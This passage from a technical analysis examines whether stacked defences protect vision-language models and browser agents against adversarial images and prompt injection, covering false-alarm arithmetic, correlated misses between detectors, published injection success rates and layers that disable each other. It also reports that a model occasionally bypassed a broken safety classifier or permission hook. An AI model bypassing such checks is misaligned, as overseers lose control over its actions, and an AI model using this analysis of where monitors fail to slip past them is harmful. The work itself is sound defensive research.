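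The consolidating model, Gemma-3-27B, never receives the image. Its prompt includes a warning that the caption of the unaltered image may be the least reliable. The model looks for objects that appear in most captions and drops those that appear in only one or two. For one attacked photo, the caption of the unaltered image described a coconut beauty product, but the captions of the copies repeatedly mentioned a snowy park with a bench. The final caption described the park.

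The main tests used 1,000 COCO photos, three attacks with a budget of 16/255, and three small open models. The caption score measures how close the model's caption is in meaning to one written by a person. The ranges cover the three attacks.

| Model | Clean images flagged | Attacks detected | Caption score under attack, undefended | Caption score under attack, VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.0% | 99.1–99.8% | 0.268–0.440 | 0.673–0.716 |
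| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.217–0.305 | 0.655–0.709 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 91.2–98.7% | 0.484–0.565 | 0.689–0.711 |

Scores on clean images stayed within 0.002 of the undefended models' 0.703 to 0.723.

VALD's weakest detection result was on Qwen, where it missed 8.8% of MixAttack images, but most of those images probably did little harm. If they had been typical successes for the attacker, consolidating captions for every image would have raised the average score by about 0.012. It raised the score by only 0.001.

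VALD can fail when the altered copies of an image share a mistake, because a majority is good evidence only if the copies tend to go wrong in different ways. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy photo of two motorcycles in which most of the copies produced captions with three. The final caption also had three, and the consolidating model's output gave cropping as a possible reason that other captions had two. The edge of a car at the side may have caused the error. Extra copies don't necessarily help, since the caption score against M-Attack rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve.

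### What an alarm leads to

When VALD finds an image suspicious, it runs a slower check. False alarms are fairly harmless because a clean image sent through all four stages still gets a good caption. When Kadvil and colleagues ran the full process on every clean image, LLaVA's score rose slightly, from 0.723 to 0.733. A false alarm therefore delays the user by about 21 seconds, which is tolerable for one photo but not for an agent that takes a screenshot after every click.

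Refusal is faster but much more disruptive, as CIDER's results showed. Cleaning falls between the two. If a system purified only suspicious images, only those images would lose detail, but an attack that raised no suspicion would also escape cleaning.

In some systems, the response depends on the type of problem. *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes a screening model that sorts requests into 45 policy categories and, depending on the category, blocks the request, reframes it with instructions about what a safe answer should contain, or forwards it. This suits harmful requests, where a safe partial answer often exists. It is less useful for a wrong caption, because the system doesn't identify which part is wrong.

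The developer also has to decide what happens when a check crashes or times out. A system that fails open carries on without the check, which gives attackers a reason to look for inputs that crash the check. A system that fails closed stops until the check works again. If five layers each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a system that fails closed is unavailable about 0.5% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent keep reading pages but hold all purchases, downloads and messages until the validator is back.

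Whatever the rule, the agent must not be able to get around it, because a broken check that an agent can bypass has in effect failed open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that during internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally bypassed a broken safety classifier or permission hook (code that checks an action before it runs). These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

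### How many alarms are real

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Kadvil and colleagues report a precision of 1 for every attack on every model, but those rows of their results contain only attacked images, so no false alarm was possible. The figures therefore don't show how often VALD raises false alarms. The clean images are in separate rows, where the precision is 0 because there were no attacks to catch.

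In tests on mixtures of clean and attacked images, precision with LLaVA was about 0.96 when half the images were attacks. It fell to about 0.57 when 5% were attacks, although VALD still caught practically all of them.

Attacks are probably much rarer than that in ordinary use. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks detected and $f$ the false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

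Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a check detects 99% of attacks with a 4% false alarm rate. Among 100,000 images there are 100 attacks, and the check catches 99 of them. It also flags 3,996 of the 99,900 harmless images. Only 99 of the 4,095 flagged images, about 2.4%, are attacks.

Better detection would barely change this, since catching all 100 attacks would still leave precision at about 2.4%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 50%.

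A cascade can tolerate such low precision. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, VALD would send about 4% of images through the later stages, and the average time would be about 2.8 seconds. If VALD instead blocked every image it flagged, it would refuse about 40 harmless images for each attack it stopped.

### False alarms across several layers

False alarms accumulate when any layer can block. If layer $i$ has a false alarm rate of $f_i$ and the errors are independent, the rate for the whole stack is

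$$1-\prod_i(1-f_i).$$

For example, a stack of SnapGuard (14% false positives), FlowGuard (2.4%), VALD (4%) and DeAction (roughly 7%) would interrupt about 25% of harmless steps if the layers' errors were independent. An agent would then almost never finish a 20-step task without an interruption. The total could be as low as 14% if the layers mostly flagged the same inputs, or as high as 27% if they never did. These rates come from different kinds of data, so a real stack could do better or worse. Still, a developer can't simply turn on every layer at its published threshold.

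The usual remedy is to raise every layer's alarm threshold, which also makes each layer miss more attacks. Suppose a developer will accept a total false alarm rate of 1% and has five detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.93 and with scores for clean and adversarial images that follow bell curves of equal width. One detector using the full 1% would catch about 40% of attacks. If the five split it evenly, each gets about 0.2% and catches only about 21%.

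If the five detectors' errors are independent, together they catch about 70% of attacks, many more than one detector alone. But if they all catch the same attacks and raise false alarms on different images, they catch only 21%, about half as many as the single detector. Adding layers can therefore make a system less safe when false alarms are limited.

### A stack in commercial use

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) lists, in order, the main layers of defence around Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser and takes screenshots of the pages it visits. Anthropic first trains the model on a growing collection of attacks. Classifiers that the company calls probes then scan incoming web content, and if one detects a likely attack, the system warns the model to treat the content with suspicion. Another classifier compares the actions the model proposes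 with the user's request and blocks any that don't match.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also describes permissions, a list of blocked sites, and confirmation prompts before certain risky actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. When a classifier flags a risk, the system blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval. The stack mainly combines input screening with action validation, plus a model that itself resists attacks. None of the listed measures cleans the image, smooths its embedding or compares it with a caption.

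The action classifier has access to the latest screenshot, so unlike the judge in Google's Chrome agent, it is exposed to whatever the attacker has put on the page.

Anthropic tests the stack with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will process. The figures below are attack success rates for models that reason before answering.

| Test | Model | No injection safeguards | With probes | With probes and action classifier |
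|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, earlier test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | not reported |
| Browser, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Browser, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | not reported | 0% |
| Browser, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | not reported | 0% |
| Browser, September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | not reported | 0% |
| Computer use, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | not reported |
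| Computer use, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | not reported |
| Computer use, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | not reported |
| Computer use, September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | not reported |

The September browser test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The attacks reached the agent through screenshots or page text. Professional testers had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were fixed and not adapted to the current safeguards. Even with no successes in 110 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could plausibly be as high as 2.7%.

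A perfect score can mean little when the attacks are weak. In an earlier browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 even without the probes and classifier, so Anthropic retired the test. When professional testers supplied stronger attacks, 3.8% of those that reached the same model succeeded without the safeguards.

In the computer-use test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and could refine its attacks on those same scenarios. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in two scenarios. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, although the attacks may have changed between the two tests. Most of the improvement seems to come from the model, because the probes made no difference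 to Fable 5.1's result.

Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's tests also show a possible risk of handing suspicious requests to a different model. Separate classifiers look for dangerous requests about computer security and biology, and when one flags a request, an older Claude model answers instead. In the browser test, sessions handed to Opus 4.8 made up 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1 but 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About 17% of the attempts with a handover succeeded, compared with about 1% of those without one. The scenarios that triggered the handover may have been more dangerous to begin with, and the handover made no difference on an outside benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Still, an attacker who can trigger a classifier may be able to switch the session to a model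 that is easier to attack.

All these results concern written instructions and similar tricks. They are good evidence that the stack stops fixed attacks of that kind, but no evidence about whether it stops the perturbed photo or the optimised screen patch.

### Four premises

The case for stacking defences starts from the fact that no complete fix exists. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If every layer lets some attacks through, it seems sensible to make an attacker get past several. Anthropic makes this argument for its probes and action classifier, writing that an attack would have to "defeat both independently".

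The argument depends on four premises:

1. Each layer stops some attacks.
2. The layers miss different attacks.
3. Adding a layer does not weaken the others.
4. An attacker cannot cheaply satisfy all the layers at once.

If the premises hold, a stack lets through fewer attacks than its best layer alone, even when the attacker knows how the stack works.

The second premise determines how much a layer adds. Suppose one layer misses 20% of attacks and another misses 30%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of attacks pass both. If the second layer misses every attack that the first one misses, 20% still pass, and the second layer adds only running costs and false alarms. Ren and colleagues report a result close to this second case. On LLaVA-1.5, 68% of harmful requests succeeded without a defence, 54% with the screening model alone, 55% with a second model alone that reviewed the answer,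 and 53% with both.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides an agent into seven parts, including its memory and tools, and argues that a control on one part can't detect an attack confined to another. A screenshot filter, for example, can't find a malicious instruction that the agent reads from its own memory. This is a good theoretical reason to defend every part an attacker can reach. It doesn't show that two defences on the path of the same image will miss different attacks, because an adversarial image usually affects several parts in turn.

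The third premise can fail if a layer removes signs that another layer needs, and the fourth can fail even if the other three hold for every fixed attack. Both premises are claims about how layers behave together, so testing each layer separately can't establish them.

### Whether each layer stops some attacks

The first premise is true of all five types of layer for at least some attacks. Blur, Feature-Space Smoothing, PIP, MirrorCheck and DeAction, which represent the five types, each stopped most of the attacks in at least one test.

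But a layer that stops one attack may do nothing about another, so the number of layers in a stack is a poor guide to how many protect against a particular attack. Only action validation can reliably stop the plausible pop-up, so all five layers would protect against it little better than the validator alone, and the other four would each add delay or false alarms. The validator, in turn, is useless against the perturbed photo.

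How much a layer helps depends on the setting as well as the attack, so a developer can't assume that one proven on text will add much for screenshots. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, which mostly read text, probes cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and from 56.87% to 12.80% with a stronger attacker. On screens, the same probes made no difference for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, though there were few successful attacks left to stop. They lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 4.86% to 1.04% when it answered without reasoning first.

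A layer can also increase the number of successful attacks. The undefended Llama 3.2 Vision in Ren and colleagues' tests complied with only 6% of harmful requests, mainly because 73% of its answers were irrelevant, nonsensical or otherwise failed to follow the request. The screening model's guidance lowered that share to 39%, but compliance with harmful requests rose to 26%. The guidance seems to have helped the model understand requests, including harmful ones. On Qwen2.5, the same layer left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 64% compared with 63%.

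Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on the layer, model and type of attack. A developer needs to check each combination, which only requires running the same attacks with and without the layer. Anthropic's September browser results can't be used for this check because they report the probes and the action classifier only together. In the earlier result for Opus 4.5, probes lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the classifier may account for most of the reduction, but Anthropic has since retrained the probes.

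## Whether the layers miss the same attacks

The second premise of the argument for stacking is that the layers miss different attacks. We can't tell whether they do from each layer's miss rate alone. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they could miss anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

For an attack picked at random, let $M_1$ be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 if not, and define $M_2$ the same way for the second layer. The averages of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $M_1M_2$ is 1 only when both layers miss the attack, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so the joint miss rate equals $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance of the misses.

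The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If each layer misses 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
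|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second layer can therefore be worth having even when the misses are correlated. But at a correlation of 0.5, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of 5.5.

When layers differ in strength, the correlation between their misses can also be low even if the weaker layer adds no protection. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.33. At that value, the weaker layer stops none of the attacks that get past the stronger one.

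The formula applies when both layers receive the same input, so it doesn't cover a stack in which one layer alters the image before passing it to the next.

### Shared misses from difficulty alone

Two layers can miss the same attacks without sharing any component, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped that programs written by separate teams to do the same job would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such programs fail independently on average only if every input is equally difficult.

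Their argument carries over to defences. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a layer, picked at random from those a developer might build, misses attack $x$. Two layers picked separately both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all attacks gives

$$\mathbb E[\theta^2]=\big(\mathbb E[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the joint miss rate if the layers miss attacks independently. The variance is zero if all attacks are equally difficult and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty raises the joint miss rate above that level.

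Suppose a layer has a 2% chance of missing each of 90% of attacks and an 82% chance of missing each of the other 10%. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%. If two such layers' results are independent for any given attack, both miss with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%. Across all attacks, their misses still have a correlation of 0.64.

Adding more layers of this sort helps little, because nearly all the attacks that get past two layers are difficult ones, and each further layer misses 82% of those. Three layers together would miss about 5.5% of attacks, and five would miss about 3.7%. If the layers missed attacks independently, those figures would be 0.1% and 0.001%.

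Different attacks may be difficult for layers that work differently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a later model in which each development method has its own difficulty function. The covariance between the two functions, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Suppose two layers have the same 2% and 82% miss rates as before, but the 10% of attacks that are difficult for one do not overlap with the 10% that are difficult for the other. They would jointly miss only 0.36% of attacks, fewer than the 1% expected from independent layers.

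A developer should hope for this, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real system without measuring. They also warn against choosing a second layer only because it differs from the first. If that layer misses many attacks overall, the pair can miss more than it would with a better layer that shares more of the first layer's misses.

Experiments with software suggest that redundancy can improve reliability even when failures are not fully independent. Littlewood and colleagues describe one in which 27 versions of a program each ran a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have, yet groups of three deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version. Reliability varied widely between groups, and some were less reliable than some single versions.

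### Seven safeguards around a language model

Security guides often recommend stacking safeguards, but Alotaibi and Ahmed say nobody had measured the overlap between any two safeguards for language models before their August 2026 study. They protected Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 with seven safeguards and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, all in text. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced.

The study distinguishes three quantities that people tend to confuse:

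- *Same behaviours.* The attacker writes separate prompts for each safeguard, and the comparison is whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- *Same inputs.* Both safeguards receive identical prompts, and the comparison is whether they miss the same ones. The joint miss formula requires this quantity.
- *Whole stack.* The attacker targets all the safeguards working together.

None of them determines the others. For example, a text filter might miss one wording of a request and a guard model might miss another, though each would catch the wording the other missed. The two safeguards would then miss the same behaviour but not the same inputs.

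The table gives the results for Vicuna. The first attack searched for combinations of framing sentences to put around each request. The second used a language model to rewrite the request itself. The last column covers 800 prompts from the first attack that every safeguard was tested on.

| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Shared prompts blocked, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
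| None | 74% | 22% | 0 |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% | does not block |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 0 |
| Check for odd tokens | 74% | 24% | 7 |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 30 |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 0 |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | does not block |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 786 |

### The control from repeated attacks

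On the same-behaviours measure, the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These figures don't by themselves show that the safeguards have a common weakness, because largely the same requests also succeeded each time Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack against Vicuna with no safeguard. The average correlation between those three runs was 0.62.

Five of the 15 pairs exceeded that control, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the control differed by 0.094, and the typical uncertainty interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. No pair of safeguards was therefore distinguishable from two runs of the same attack on an undefended model.

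This means the experiment can't attribute the overlap to the safeguards, although a correlation of 0.6 is too far from zero to suggest that they fail independently. Much of the overlap came from the difficulty of the requests. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against undefended Vicuna lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The same adjustment lowered it by 34% on Llama-2.

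Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but this is weak evidence that the guard and the other layers miss different attacks, because the guard missed very few prompts in the first attack. The method works less well on good defences, which are the ones developers most want to know about.

The guard's miss rate also depended heavily on the attacker, rising from 3% in the first attack to 19% in the second, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. Any joint miss rate calculated from the 3% figure would have been far too low for the second attacker.

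### Identical prompts and the assembled stack

When the safeguards received identical prompts, two of them had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything and both passed on Vicuna's own answers. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800 prompts. A developer who calculated correlations without checking the undefended model might conclude that these safeguards share a blind spot, when at these settings they blocked few or no prompts.

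A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model's.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the layers together, leaving out the guard model so that there would be enough successes to compare. Multiplying the success rates against each of the six layers on Vicuna would predict that about 14% of attacks succeed. Counting the requests that had beaten all six separately gives a less naive prediction of 47%. The measured rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer, so combining the six helped, but much less than either prediction implied. None of the four pairs they tested did better than the stronger layer alone.

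Predictions for harmless prompts were also wrong. When tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them, so a developer would expect the stack to have a false refusal rate of 0.60, but the measured rate was 0.83. The stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone, so overlap can't explain the gap. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers it, so the others no longer operate under the conditions in which they were tested.

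### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang found a pair of layers with much less overlap. The October 2026 study covers 1,119 written agent actions, such as commands and other tool calls, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were four language models acting as judges. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
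|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The judge in the second row misses fewer actions than the rules do, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pair the other judge with it rather than with the rules. But the two judges together miss four times as many actions as the other judge and the rules together. By the joint miss formula, the two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43.

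To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts them into a count of equivalent layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g},\qquad g=(p_1p_2\cdots p_k)^{1/k}.$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the $k$ layers' miss rates. The count is the number of independent layers, each with a miss rate of $g$, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. For the two judges, $\ln 0.052$ divided by $\ln 0.105$ gives about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of an independent layer. The count is about 2.1 for the rules and the judge, and 1.2 for the two layers in the difficulty example above, which jointly miss 6.8%.

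When the layers' misses overlap completely, the count is 1 only if their miss rates are equal. Unequal rates raise the minimum, so the count means little unless the minimum is also given. A blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions had a count above 1.9 when paired with each judge, but the minimum for each pair was above 1.8.

The pattern held for other pairs. If actions referred to a human reviewer are counted as missed, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge to between 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers. Using judges from different companies barely helped, since a DeepSeek judge and an OpenAI judge together were equivalent to 1.26 layers.

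A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it would add to a stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any group of three judges already stopped every additional action that these rules caught, so the rules did not improve stacks with three judges.

### The limits of the rule layer's independence

The count of equivalent layers measures how much the layers' misses overlap, not how many attacks the layers stop. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks count as two layers, but together they still miss 81%.

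The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two sets that its developers had used to tune or patch the rules. In a third set, covering cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Even if its misses on that set are independent of a judge's, the rules only roughly halve the number of dangerous actions that get past the judge.

It is also uncertain whether the layers miss attacks independently. Seven joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang had set a statistical test for independence before collecting the final judges' answers, and no pair of rules and judge passed it. On another research team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between complete overlap and the level expected under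 independence.

The judges may miss the same cases because some actions are hard to recognise as dangerous, so their overlap doesn't prove that they reason alike. Yang estimated that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured and misses are counted.

Another text study suggests that detectors needn't be as different as rules and language models to complement each other. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors of planted instructions on 255 attacks. DeBERTa, a small trained classifier, missed none of the attacks in the tool category but 36% of the hidden ones. GPT-4o missed 21% of the tool attacks and 14% of the hidden ones. The paper's system, which predicts which detectors will be reliable for each input and consults those, missed 6.3% of attacks overall. GPT-4o missed 11.8%, the fewest of any single detector that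 let a reasonable share of harmless inputs through. PIGuard missed 9.8% but blocked almost two thirds of harmless inputs. The rates per category don't show how many attacks two detectors both missed, but they are a good sign that detectors differ in which attacks they tend to miss.

### What carries over to images

A limited search found no study that ran two defences on the same adversarial images and counted how many both missed. The second premise therefore appears not to have been tested directly on the layers in this kind of stack.

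The closest evidence on a vision-language model is Ren and colleagues' result on LLaVA-1.5. Using two layers instead of one lowered the success rate of harmful requests by only one or two percentage points, to 53%. If the second layer had stopped the same share of the requests that got past the first as it stopped when used alone, about 44% would have succeeded. This suggests that the layers miss many of the same attacks, but the totals don't show which attacks passed both layers, and one layer may have interfered with the other.

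The mathematics applies to images unchanged, because it only requires that each layer either catches an attack or misses it. The effect of varying difficulty almost certainly applies too, since attacks range from faint perturbations that a little blur removes to ones designed to survive it. The numbers don't transfer, so a joint miss rate of 5.2% for two judges that check commands can't serve as an estimate for two detectors that check photographs.

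The comparison between rules and judges supports the narrower conclusion that layers relying on different information are better candidates for a stack. A vision encoder is the main thing that layers in an image stack may share.

| Defence | Vision encoder it depends on |
|---|---|
| SnapGuard | None of the model's; it measures edges and runs text recognition |
| Feature-Space Smoothing | The protected model's |
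| PIP and FlowGuard | The protected model's, through later internal values or predictions |
| JailGuard | The protected model's, through its answers |
| MirrorCheck | A separate one, which may be of the same type |
| DeAction | The one in the model acting as judge |
| Permission list for browser requests | None |

An altered dog photo can fool the model if its embedding is nearly the same as that of a real photo of a fire hydrant. The altered photo can also pass a distribution check on the embedding and a consistency check that uses the same encoder, so those two checks are not independent layers.

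### Separate encoders

Giving each check its own encoder may help, but the same image can fool separate encoders. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that an image made using LLaVA-1.6's encoder also worked on nine models the attacker hadn't used, with a success rate of 44.3%. The nine included commercial models, though some of the nine may have related encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports that attacking only the encoder takes less memory and time than attacking a whole model, so an encoder shared by several checks is also an easier target.

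*VEAttack* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In tests on 1,000 photos with a budget of 16/255, adversarial images made using the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL rarely spoiled the captions of other models. The suggested explanation is that these larger encoders represent images so differently that a change that matters to one barely affects another. If so, a developer should choose a checker's encoder by testing whether attacks transfer to it. A different brand name is not enough, just as a different vendor wasn't enough for the judges. MirrorCheck's accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of encoder.

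Using a second vision-language model as a judge could add a further weakness, because models may react to the same surface features. *Omni-UBench* (2026) includes harmless combinations of pictures and text whose wording resembles known attacks. Several guard models flagged many of them, and Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged 37% of one group. These false alarms don't show that the guards miss the same attacks, but they are a reason to test whether they do.

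### Layers with a common encoder and different misses

Layers that share an encoder may still miss different attacks. In the tests described earlier, PIP caught nearly all strong perturbations but missed most of the faintest ones, while a smoothed CLIP encoder withstood small perturbations but not large ones. If both layers examined the original image, smoothing might stop the faint perturbations that PIP misses, and PIP might catch the strong ones that defeat smoothing. That would resemble the favourable case in which a different group of attacks is difficult for each layer to stop.

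This is only a prediction. The two sets of results come from different models and attacks, and an attacker might find a medium strength that beats both layers. But it shows why we need to measure whether the layers miss the same attacks, rather than infer it from a diagram of the components they share.

The text experiments support the same caution. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected their safeguards to fail together because they all surrounded the same model, but the difficulty of the requests explained most of the overlap in failures on Vicuna. They suggest separating the two causes by varying the underlying model while keeping the defences fixed. An equivalent experiment for images would run the same attacks through the same pair of checks, first with a common encoder and then with different ones. If the joint miss rate fell by more than the changes in each check's own miss rate could explain,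 the common encoder would be a likely cause of the joint misses.

Testing whether two layers miss the same attacks takes many images. If no attack out of 100 got past both layers, the true rate at which both miss could still be about 3%. That is three times the 1% expected if each layer missed 10% of attacks independently. The test should also include the undefended model, so that it doesn't credit the layers with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

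### Correlation depends on the mix of attacks

Tests should measure each type of attack separately. If half the attacks are perturbed photos and half are plausible pop-ups, two pixel-based detectors might each miss 10% of the photos, independently, and all of the pop-ups. Each detector would then miss 55% of the attacks overall, and both would miss 50.5%, compared with the roughly 30% that independence would predict. The correlation between their misses would be 0.82. Someone who saw only that correlation might replace one of the detectors, even though together they miss only 1% of the photos and no pixel-based replacement would stop the pop-ups.

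For the perturbed photo, a developer therefore needs two layers that fail on different perturbations. The developer could pair PIP with smoothing, or MirrorCheck with an encoder that resists transferred attacks. An action validator doesn't help here, even if its errors are independent of the other layers' errors.

A layer that doesn't process the image can help more against the screen patch. A permission list can block a request to an unlisted site even when the patch has fooled both the agent and a judge that receives the same screenshot, but it can't stop the agent from choosing the wrong product on a permitted site.

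A written instruction is the closest match to the pairing of rules and judges. A screener has to read the planted text, while a permission list checks where the resulting request would go. Fainter text may therefore escape the screener without changing the destination that the list checks. For the pop-up, overlap between the layers' misses hardly matters, because only the list is likely to catch it.

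## How one layer can disable another

The third premise of the argument for stacking is that adding a layer does not weaken the others. This premise fails when layers interfere, meaning that one layer changes, removes or adds something a later layer depends on.

Interference between layers can make a stack weaker than one of its layers alone. Two layers that simply miss the same attacks don't cause this problem. If both inspect the same image and either can block it, the pair stops at least as many attacks as the better layer alone. For an example of interference, suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks on raw images. A developer adds a cleaner in front of it, which neutralises half the attacks but removes most of the traces the detector relies on, so the detector catches only 20% of the rest. The stack then lets through 40% of attacks, compared with 10% for the detector alone.

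A developer can look for interference by running the same inputs through each layer alone and then through the whole stack. If one layer stops an attack alone but the stack lets it through, the layers have probably interfered with each other. Interference is also likely if every layer allows a harmless input alone but the stack blocks it, as happened with 23 prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests.

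### Thirteen defences in 66 configurations

In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences against instructions planted in text. They compared 66 configurations: no defence, each defence alone, 27 pairs, 20 triples and five stacks of four. The smaller configurations were all subsets of the stacks of four, so the team could see what changed when they removed a layer. They recorded 26,222 agent runs, mostly on AgentDojo with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent. In the main test, they ran each configuration on the same 40 harmless tasks and 240 fixed attacks.

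The table below includes six of the defences. Delimiters puts markers around external content, and Spotlighting adds markers within it. ToolFilter limits which tools the agent can use, and TaskShield checks the tool calls the agent proposes. CommandSans deletes command-like text from tool outputs, and PromptArmor neutralises suspicious text in them.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
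|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% |
| ToolFilter | 52.5% | 52.9% | 4.2% |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% |
| ToolFilter, CommandSans | 52.5% | 50.8% | 3.3% |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter, CommandSans | 50.0% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0% |

The four-layer stack in the last row stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only two of the 40 harmless tasks. During the 240 attacks, the agent never used a tool that could change anything, so the stack was safe mainly because the agent had stopped working.

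With only one of the stack's four defences in place, the agent completed 57.5% to 72.5% of harmless tasks. If the defences had reduced completion independently, the agent would have completed about 40% with all four. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, it completed 5%. That result is partly specific to the model, since the agent completed 47.5% of tasks with Qwen-Max and 50% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the same stack. Completion with those two models was still at least 30 points lower than with no defence.

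Delimiters and ToolFilter worked much better together. Only one of the 240 attacks succeeded, and the agent used 40% fewer tokens than it did without a defence. But adding CommandSans raised the number of successful attacks from one to eight. The three-layer stack performed almost exactly like ToolFilter and CommandSans without Delimiters. Judging by the recorded runs, this was because CommandSans was deleting the markers that Delimiters had added. When Chen and colleagues repaired the stack so that the markers stayed in place, no attack succeeded. The counts are small, but together with the repair they are good evidence that CommandSans had disabled Delimiters. The repair raised completion of harmless tasks only from 50% to 52.5%, so the missing markers don't explain most of the lost usefulness.

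### Lost information, wrong order and excessive scope

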